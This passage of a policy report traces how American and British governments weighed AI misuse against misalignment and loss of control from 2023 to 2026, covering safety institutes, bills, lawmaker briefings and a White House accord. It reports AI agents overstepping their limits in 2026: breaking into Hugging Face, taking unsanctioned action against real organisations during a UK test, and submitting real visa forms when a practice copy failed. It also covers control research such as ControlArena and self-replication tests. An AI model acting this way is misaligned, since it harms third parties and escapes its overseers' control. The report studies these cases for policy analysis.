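- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities;
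- create any other risks that the institute identified.

The item on autonomy is ambiguous. It could cover a model that breaks into a company on a criminal's orders, without further help, or one that does so on its own initiative, though the word "malicious" more naturally suggests a human wrongdoer. The item on automation depends on the ones before it, since it concerns models that can build other dangerous models. Like the UK institute's tests, both items are about what models are able to do.

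Biden signed the memorandum two days after Claude's release. The institutes had already tested Claude for hacking, biology and AI development, so the list partly described existing practice. They tested a second model, o1, within six weeks.

The memorandum gave much less follow-up to autonomy than to weapons, as the table shows.

| Risk | Tests led by the US institute | Named topic in its guidance for developers | Separate classified testing |
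|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | National Security Agency to build the capacity within 120 days |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Roadmap due within 210 days |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No, led by the Energy Department | No | Energy Department to build the capacity within 120 days |
| Autonomous malicious behaviour | Yes | No | None |
| Automated AI development | Yes | No | None |

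The empty cells in the last column have an innocent explanation. Classified testing exists because some of the relevant knowledge is secret, and little about a model's autonomy is secret in the way a warhead design is. Leaving autonomy out of the guidance is harder to excuse. Biden asked the institute to advise developers on measuring weapons and hacking capabilities, preventing malicious use, and even stopping people from using models to harass or impersonate others. He could have added measuring autonomy to that list, and he had already said that the government would test for it.

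The memorandum left some room for misalignment. Its opening section acknowledged that AI systems that lacked sufficient protections could cause harm even without malicious intent. The memorandum also directed eight agencies to prioritise research on safety and trustworthiness, which could include interpretability, but "as appropriate" and with no deadline. The Energy Department, by contrast, had to send the president an assessment of nuclear and radiological risk at least once a year.

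### The taskforce and its experts

Four weeks after the memorandum, on 20 November, the US institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it would study and test AI models for risks involving CBRN weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". The list did not name autonomy, which Biden had just made a testing subject, so autonomy could only be covered under "and more". The stated aims were to keep America ahead in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology.

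The membership suggests why. It included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health. These bodies had spent decades working on weapons, networks and disease. None had a comparable history of studying whether machines would follow their operators' instructions, although the national laboratories employed many computer scientists.

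Such expertise also shaped the tests. In the US institute's hacking tests of o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency read transcripts of what the model did and judged how realistic the challenges were. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. NIST mentions no such outside help with the tests of AI development. The government had far more expertise to offer on weapons and hacking, so a developer's staff were likely to learn more from officials about those subjects.

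Some of the people who built the institute's testing capacity had the same background. In a podcast from the research organisation RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra described moving into biosecurity during the Covid pandemic, working at the White House science office and then, at NIST, building the federal government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities. Her career is only one example, and there was an obvious good reason to hire her. But an institute that recruits from biosecurity will probably design better tests for biological risks than for disobedience by AI models.

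### The British remit

The UK institute had a wider remit from the start. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2023, the British government listed loss of control as one of four areas to evaluate, along with dual-use capabilities such as weapons and hacking, AI's effects on society, and the safety and security of AI systems. Staff were to study whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

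The British institute also tested abilities, so its approach had the same limitation as the American one. But loss of control was a permanent part of its work and didn't depend on a president adding it to a list. The institute could recruit staff and commission research on the subject, and the shutdown task was one result.

The British government had also started with much more money. It announced £100 million in early 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025).

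### New names in 2025

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names within a few months of each other. On 14 February 2025, soon after an international AI summit in Paris, the British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute and announced a team to work on criminal misuse. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All these examples involve people using AI to do harm.

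The institute also said that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which, as Kraus points out, reversed a 2023 promise to study bias and misinformation. It did not say it would stop working on loss of control, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that the institute now focused on crime, but only one of the four areas in its founding remit, the effects of AI on society, had clearly shrunk.

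The American change went deeper. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties, as quoted by Kraus, included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Commerce Department said that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had named those three risks and also autonomy, which the new list left out.

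The word "demonstrable" also raised the standard of proof. In mid-2025 an official could demonstrate that a model answered questions about pathogens better than its predecessor. Showing that a model would try to escape control usually meant relying on contrived experiments such as Apollo's. A body that works only on demonstrable risks will tend to postpone work on a danger whose early signs are ambiguous.

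The political mood was turning against concern about AI risk of every kind, not just misalignment. Kraus notes that the G7's 2025 statement on AI did not use the word "safety" or mention AI-assisted biological threats. JD Vance, the US vice-president, complained at the Paris summit about "hand-wringing" over safety. Kraus does not blame Trump alone, since France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose AI in 2023 while promoting its own AI companies. Weapons testing survived better than most work on AI risk, at least in the United States, where it was one of the few parts of the old agenda that the new administration wanted to keep.

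### Control in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan, which Kraus describes as mainly hostile to regulation, recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. It also gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models, together with their developers, for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

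But the plan also contained a section on interpretability, control and robustness. It recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation to advance all three. It argued that people poorly understood how frontier models worked inside, and that unpredictable models were hard to use in defence or other settings where lives were at stake.

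This recommendation came closer to addressing misalignment than anything in NIST's draft guidance. The administration disliked talk of safety, but it accepted that control was worth studying because the armed forces needed reliable systems. The recommendation had no budget, though, and a system reliable enough for military use may still have goals its developers have not noticed.

### British money for alignment and control

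The UK institute did more visible work on loss of control after its name changed. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and smuggling out its own weights. With Redwood Research, a non-profit, it released ControlArena, software for experiments in AI control, meaning precautions that limit the harm a model can do even if it is trying to get round them. RepliBench measures capability, as the shutdown task did, whereas ControlArena addresses misalignment in the full sense because it is designed for the possibility that the model itself is the adversary.

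The clearest evidence that the institute had not abandoned misalignment is the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute announced it on 30 July 2025, a week after the American plan, with individual grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Some of the support came from companies and charities, so British taxpayers spent less than £15 million. The fund is also small compared with what developers spend on training models.

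The institute's view of the risk also seems to have survived its change of name. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of lawmakers that the institute believed, though without certainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the Associated Press (2026). Ministers had explained the new name 21 months earlier with examples of weapons and crime.

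### Budgets

The Associated Press puts the American body's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's. By then the American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Alignment Project's £15 million, about $20 million at the time, equaled roughly two years of the American budget, though researchers would spend it over a longer period.

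These totals do not show how either body divided its money between misuse and misalignment. They also understate the American government's spending on weapons tests, because the members of TRAINS bring their own staff, laboratories and equipment. NIST says that TRAINS included participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Work on control had no comparable group of well-funded partners, apart from whatever DARPA decided to contribute. A small central budget is therefore a bigger problem for misalignment work than for weapons testing, even if officials have no preference between them.

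### Did the security label cut misalignment work or shelter it?

In Britain, the "security" label did not reduce work on misalignment and may have protected it. The institute publicly gave up work on bias and free speech, the subjects most likely to cause a dispute with Washington. Kraus reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called Biden-era censorship. An institute that called itself a security body and did no work on free speech was harder to attack on those grounds. It could keep studying models that escape human control, because that is also a security problem.

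The argument that the new name protected alignment research rests mostly on timing, however. No public evidence shows that ministers would have cut this research under the old name, and the institute might have funded just as much of it without the new one. The new money could also have come from concern about more capable models, which was growing anyway.

The "security" label did less to protect misalignment work in the United States, where there was less of it to protect. The US institute had already written its guidance about misuse and organised its taskforce around weapons under Biden, when "safety" was still in its name. Lutnick was also wary of the label, and when he announced CAISI he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Action Plan's section on control is the best American evidence that the label protected misalignment work,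 but it was a recommendation to several agencies, and CAISI's own list of risks did not include autonomy.

Developers' work with the institutes leaned towards misuse risks under both governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both renamed bodies tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to get round Claude's refusals, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company says the findings helped it strengthen its tools against malicious use. This is good evidence that government testers changed what a developer built, but it doesn't show that Anthropic neglected anything else to do so, and the company was backing the UK institute's alignment fund in the same year.

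## What legislators were told and wrote into bills, 2023–2025

The testing institutes relied on companies' cooperation, which legislators can compel. Many people who worked on AI risk assumed that politicians would take warnings about weapons seriously but dismiss warnings about uncontrollable machines as science fiction. If they were right, legislators' own preferences would explain much of the official focus on misuse. Otherwise, the people briefing them may have helped create that focus by leaving out warnings they expected legislators to dismiss.

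### Congressional staff in 2023

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, describes one early test of the assumption. In it, hath interviews Akash, who worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety. The center had organised the extinction statement of May 2023. Akash held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. He had first consulted 10 to 20 specialists in AI governance, and a fairly prominent one told him not to go.

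Most staffers were busy people who knew little about AI and were grateful to ask someone basic questions. He had half expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but some said they were already worried about systems like SkyNet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Staffers also asked about deepfakes, and about how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China.

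Their interest rarely led to action. Many were glad that somebody else was working on extinction risk and had no plans to work on it themselves. Staff in about one office in ten said their member was considering introducing or helping to write legislation. Akash counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about the risk and were well placed to help.

Akash seldom tested the harder part of the assumption, because he usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of threats. In a later comment under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he recalled taking the list from an overview by Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. He liked that it covered risks that felt "less speculative", such as malicious use, while still including rogue AI. He came to regret the emphasis and said he would stress loss of control more if he did it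 again. The staffers were willing to listen to talk of extinction, but Akash had given most of them little chance to accept or reject misalignment as its cause.

### British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, raised the subject more directly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports on meetings she held as a policy adviser there between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of those she met were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

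At least four in five were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She therefore began with the names on the 2023 extinction statement, then explained how developers train AI systems and why they don't fully understand the result. She illustrated loss of control with an Apollo Research experiment in which models schemed against their operators. She also quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who had told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious users.

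At the end of each briefing, García Martínez asked the parliamentarian to support a public statement, and one in three did. Early on, several staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she had given 140 introductory briefings and ControlAI had more than 100 supporters. After the first 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and recruitment became easier.

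The signatures are limited evidence of concern about misalignment, because the statement doesn't mention misalignment or loss of control. It repeats the experts' warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and includes a call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian who was worried that terrorists might use a superintelligent system could honestly sign it. Still, the signatures show that the strongest language about AI risk didn't frighten these politicians away, although the early advisers had predicted it would.

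### How much the accounts prove

Almost all the evidence comes from people with a stake in it. Akash and García Martínez judged their own meetings, and ControlAI needs donors. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compared the campaign with eight others, but its authors belong to a community that some ControlAI staff helped found, a conflict they disclose. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and reported that about half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Thirty-two of the 125 sat in the devolved legislatures and had no vote on bills at Westminster.

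Akash and García Martínez also warn that their hosts, out of politeness, would never have told them the meeting was a waste of time. A commenter who said he had tried similar work in Washington went further, arguing that congressional offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen and that the least powerful members are the easiest to meet. García Martínez's answer was to count actions such as signatures, introductions and offers to sponsor events. These are better evidence than compliments, but a politician can do all of them without spending much time or political capital.

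Politicians who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk are probably more open to it than those who ignore the email. The accounts of these discussions refute the claim that politicians never listen to talk of extinction, but they leave open whether a talk about bioweapons would have been received more readily. Nobody tested this by briefing some politicians on misuse alone and similar ones on loss of control alone, then comparing how much each group did.

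Campaigners of either kind were also a small part of what politicians heard. García Martínez says that MPs and their staff often told her that technology firms lobbied them about AI's benefits. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, according to lgonza, British ministers held at least 530 documented AI-related meetings with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is lopsided because companies target ministers more than backbenchers. But it suggests that concern about misalignment competed with enthusiasm for growth at least as much as with concern about weapons.

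### Whether to lead with the main danger

Advocates disagree about what to do with such evidence. One approach is to start with harms that officials already recognise. A politician who accepts that AI can help a terrorist has accepted that AI can be dangerous, and a government that builds a body to test AI for weapons risks has staff and access that it can later use for control risks. Dario Amodei made the second point to senators in July 2023, when he called a testing regime a scaffolding.

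Advocates have followed this approach more often than they have defended it in print. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes a submission to an international consultation by around ten civil-society organisations. Most had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, yet their final text named no risks, not even hacking. They wanted to start a conversation and feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA pushed for the risks to be named, and when that failed, it declined to sign and sent its own text. CeSIA's head calls the other groups' choice a defensible bet, and admits that CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional.

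Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, argued the opposite in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, which was that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped out humanity. He thought this could start within three years.

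Soares thinks that leading with a lesser danger does harm even when the message is well received. It uses up scarce time with a politician and may discourage one who has begun to worry about the larger danger. It also makes the advocate look evasive, since listeners notice when a proposed remedy is far too small for the catastrophe the speaker privately expects. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he added that anyone who talks only about AI-assisted bioweapons this year will have less credibility next year when they say that everyone may die.

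Soares's evidence has limits. He was promoting a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and much of his case rested on praise from early readers. He and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That support is striking in a field usually associated with weapons and hostile states, but the sample is tiny. Soares acknowledged that most elected officials declined to comment and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public.

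Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, drew different lessons from the governor's 2024 veto. Soares had urged the drafters to write openly about extinction. His friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares pointed to the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who described AI regulation as benefiting China or established companies. He thought this showed that politicians had mistaken a response to a mortal danger for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He conceded that he and his friend could each interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

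One commenter replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents it would have won over, since AI companies and venture capitalists had lobbied against even the mild one. Soares recalled thinking that his version was less likely to pass but would have improved the public debate, though he conceded that this might be hindsight. The same commenter thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable, so candour might have worked in 2025 for reasons that did not exist in 2023. Soares's friend made a similar point. But Akash's meetings suggest that at least some staffers were ready to discuss extinction by the summer of 2023, and Soares says his own reception that summer helped persuade him that the time was right for a book.

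There is little evidence that officials who accept one danger go on to accept one that is harder to accept. CeSIA's head reports that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed governments in 2026, helped to interest ministerial staff in hacking, but that "people stopped there". A former organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, commented under Soares's essay that the group had tried to recruit people through other grievances, including copyright, with almost no success. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material there, but nobody took up the cause. The parallel is loose because copyright is a different kind of concern from weapons.

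The institutional version of the argument has a little more support. American officials spent a year mostly on weapons and hacking, then added autonomy to their list of testing subjects in 2024, but the next administration dropped it. The UK institute's remit included loss of control from the start, and the institute did more work on it and kept doing so. This evidence suggests that an institution built to address weapons can take on loss of control, but that including it from the start is safer.

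### Four proposals for law

Legislators' own texts are better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting. The table sets out four American measures from 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | Date | Provision on control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King | April 2024 | None. It covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks | A proposal to fellow senators |
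| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Counts mass harm by a model acting with little human oversight, if the act would be a serious crime for a person | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Counts loss of control among "critical safety incidents" that developers must report | Law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | September 2025 | Defines loss of control and tells the Energy Department to assess its likelihood | A bill in the Senate |

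Between April 2024 and September 2025, the most prominent bipartisan proposals in the Senate went from omitting loss of control to defining it at length. Senators already knew about the problem in 2024, since Richard Blumenthal had opened the July 2023 hearing with the public's fear of a machine out of control. Mitt Romney and his colleagues may have left it out of their April 2024 proposal because they wanted to begin with threats on which both parties agreed, which would be the door-opening approach applied to legislation.

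California's SB 1047 covered autonomous harm by AI models as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and it required developers to be able to shut their models down. Soares was right that the drafters did not present the bill as a defence against extinction, but his summary, that it more or less required annual safety reports, leaves out its provisions on the models' own conduct. Newsom's main stated objection when he vetoed the bill was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. He did not veto it because it went beyond misuse.

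SB 53 goes further on misalignment, since the catastrophic risks it asks large developers to address include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This duty concerns a model's propensities, for which none of the companies' first safety frameworks had set a threshold. Stix and colleagues note that an earlier expert report on frontier AI policy in California also discussed loss of control, so expert advice is a likelier source of the provision than a lobbying campaign.

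The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the broadest definition of loss of control. It would include an AI system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators", breaks its operators' rules, or acts beyond its intended scope. Only the definition's last item, on unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm. Read literally, the definition covers a customer-service chatbot that offers a discount it was told not to offer.

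California's lawmakers took nearly the opposite approach in SB 53, which counts an incident as loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would meet several parts of the senators' definition, but it injured nobody, so it would fall outside California's. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions encourage officials to raise false alarms, and that the resulting scepticism could make a real loss of control seem remote and speculative. A definition that requires injury has the reverse problem, because the warning comes only after someone has been hurt or killed.

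The choice of the Energy Department gives some support to the case for institution-building. In 2023 Joe Biden had asked the department to build tools for testing whether AI could help with nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Josh Hawley and Blumenthal proposed using similar capacity to test for loss-of-control risks as well. The department's experience with secret weapons research would help it handle confidential models, but would be less useful for judging whether a model was trying to deceive its testers.

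No public evidence connects these texts to the briefings. ControlAI began meeting members of Congress and their staff only in mid-2025, a few months before the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Center for AI Policy, which Akash had helped start, met more than 50 congressional staffers while drafting its own model bill, according to the introduction to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. CeSIA's head says the Center for AI Policy later failed to find funding.

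### Awareness in July 2026

By mid-2026, according to a post by CeSIA's head, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, about 7% of the total. The post says the number was "a handful" in early 2023 and has doubled roughly every five and a half months. That rate can describe only a recent stretch, because if "a handful" means five, the number doubled three times in more than three years, or about once every 13 months. The post also counts only about three members who had gone well beyond discussing the subject. The gap between the risks was plainer in the G7's 2026 ministerial declaration, which covered cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but left out loss of control.

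These counts are consistent with Carter Musheno's judgement for CSIS in July 2026 that policymakers were increasingly aware of misuse but less aware of misalignment. He was an intern there and cited no survey, so his view carries less weight than the think tank's name might suggest. But California had already legislated on misalignment, and two senators had written a detailed definition of loss of control. Fewer people were aware of misalignment than of misuse, and few of those who were aware of it were in a position to pass a law.

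Musheno wanted CAISI, the renamed American testing body, to develop common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour. Musheno also wanted developers to test for such behaviour in realistic settings before and after release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the attack and called its conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

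## National security attention to autonomous AI, 2025–2026

Senator Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions about an intrusion that no human had ordered. A few security specialists had begun planning for such events the year before, when nearly all the evidence still came from staged experiments.

### Planning for loss of control

In 2025, RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s, published a report on preparing for AI emergencies. Its researchers defined loss of control, in a passage that Stix and colleagues quote, as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition covers such failures whatever the system's motives, which suits emergency planners because they have to prepare for an emergency regardless of its cause.

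In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. MI5 mostly works against spies and terrorists, whereas this threat would come from the AI systems themselves.

The most detailed plan came from Apollo Research, in a report by Stix and colleagues that divides loss of control into deviation, bounded loss and strict loss. They wanted categories that security officials could use, so they ranked twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), using economic damage as a proxy for both. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies use to decide which other hazards count as national-level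 events. They describe their boundaries as rough and give no probabilities.

Their advice to officials deliberately avoids the question of what a model is inclined to do. They thought researchers understood capabilities and propensities too poorly to build policy on them, so they concentrated on three things outside the model:

- the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it runs;
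- its affordances, meaning the tools and opportunities that its surroundings offer it;
- its permissions, meaning what its operators authorise it to do with them.

Operators should ask whether the task requires each affordance and what else the system could do with it, then grant only the minimum permissions. Security staff already apply this principle of least privilege to human employees. It might well have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents reached the internet through an internal software store.

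Stix and colleagues don't think such limits will hold indefinitely. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider permissions in more important places, until a single failure, whether from misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, could cause a loss of control. They call this condition a "state of vulnerability" and argue, from theory and without an estimate, that a society in this state is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Governments would have to keep holding off the danger through emergency plans, testing and monitoring.

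Setting propensities aside was sensible for a first playbook. It would become a burden as a permanent policy, because each restriction makes an agent less useful, and a company that could trust its agents would need fewer restrictions.

### Two directives in June 2026

The Trump administration's main concern about AI in spring 2026 was hacking. Anthropic had revealed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), officials first tried to restrict access to the model, then realized that other companies, some of them Chinese, would soon have similar ones.

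On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency and other bodies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to let the government examine these models for 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks for agencies, including securing military networks, hiring specialists and prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime. None of them, as the Service summarises them, concerns deception, self-replication or human control. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, included evasion of human control in its definition of a dangerous model.

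The Service's analysts conclude that the order continued "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety, such as encoding alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. This is only partly right, because Biden's order had required little work on alignment. Of the eleven tasks in its main safety provisions that named a weapons, hacking or control risk, only one covered control, and that was a temporary reporting rule. The bigger change was in which risks officials were willing to name. The analysts may also have had in mind the wider agenda of the Biden years, including the safety institutes.

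Klare, writing after the July incidents, lists evidence of "rogue behavior" by advanced models as one reason for the administration's more cautious stance. He does not name any official who gave that reason, and the order's contents fit his other explanation, Mythos, much better.

Still, a threshold based on hacking ability would probably cover the models that matter most for loss of control, since a model that cannot hack would struggle to get out of its sandbox. OpenAI had used much the same reasoning for the "tripwires" in its first safety framework. The weakness is in how testers use their 30 days, which the Service describes as time to probe a model for offensive and defensive cyber uses. A tester could do this thoroughly without learning how the model behaves when it gets stuck on a task, and that behavior was the problem at OpenAI the following month.

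Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI. He told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and to ensure that any systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Unusually for an American directive, this made something close to alignment a condition for buying a product.

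But "controllable" could also have applied to vendors that summer, and officials may have wanted control over them as much as over machines. In February, Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Klare connects the memorandum to this dispute because it allows the government to drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. If a model refuses a general's order because its developer trained it to, it is aligned with the developer's intent, but the general would not call it controllable.

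### Agents outside their tests

In several incidents in summer 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems without instructions to do so. The best known was the break-in at Hugging Face, and another happened inside the British government.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes an evaluation that staff considered routine. They set agents a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times across several models. To find out what the models could do, including for criminals, staff gave them open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. In 10 of the runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

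Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who tried the challenge once would have a 92% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tried it 20 times would still have an 18% chance (0.918²⁰ ≈ 0.18). The risk probably differed between models, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a few trials can make a model look obedient, whereas a single success is enough to demonstrate a capability.

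The institute was testing for misuse and general capability when this happened. The first sign was an odd pattern of network traffic, and a score on the challenge would not have revealed it. OpenAI's agents had also been working on hacking exercises. Testing that governments and companies did largely because of hackers therefore produced, more or less by accident, some of the best evidence so far about misaligned behaviour.

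*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic that was unrelated to hacking exercises. Testers wanted a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October, along with several other unintended actions its models had taken during testing.

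The harm in the visa case was trivial, but the case is in some ways the more instructive one. Agents that break into computers during a hacking exercise are at least doing the kind of thing their testers set them to do, whereas the visa model had an ordinary clerical task and carried on with it outside the test when the test broke.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The American government's general response came on 29 September, after OpenAI had disclosed further incidents. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

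Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders nonetheless responded to the visa incident by telling developers they must disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. They warned that late notice and a failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated".

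The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to a White House account that NDTV published, it decided to:

- commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology;
- develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues";
- set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

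The task force's members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting where its charter was adopted. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, lists the three subjects of its report as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Control is therefore all or part of one of the three subjects, a larger share than it had in either administration's executive order on AI risk. The 120 days run from the charter's adoption, so the recommendations should come by mid-February 2027.

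Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, took charge of the reporting system. The day after the meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Clayton then said on television that the task force was considering requiring companies to report incidents, according to MeriTalk (2026).

The accord became slightly more concrete on 3 December, when officials met the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

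| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

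American officials now expected companies to monitor alignment, even though the president had revoked his predecessor's entire order on AI safety. However, the White House defined the purpose of this monitoring narrowly, as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the summer's incidents almost exactly, but it does not cover a model that stays within its permissions and misleads the people checking its work.

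The companies also choose and hire their own auditors, and neither the accord nor the timetable includes a penalty. A company might still comply, if only because it expects stricter measures otherwise.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

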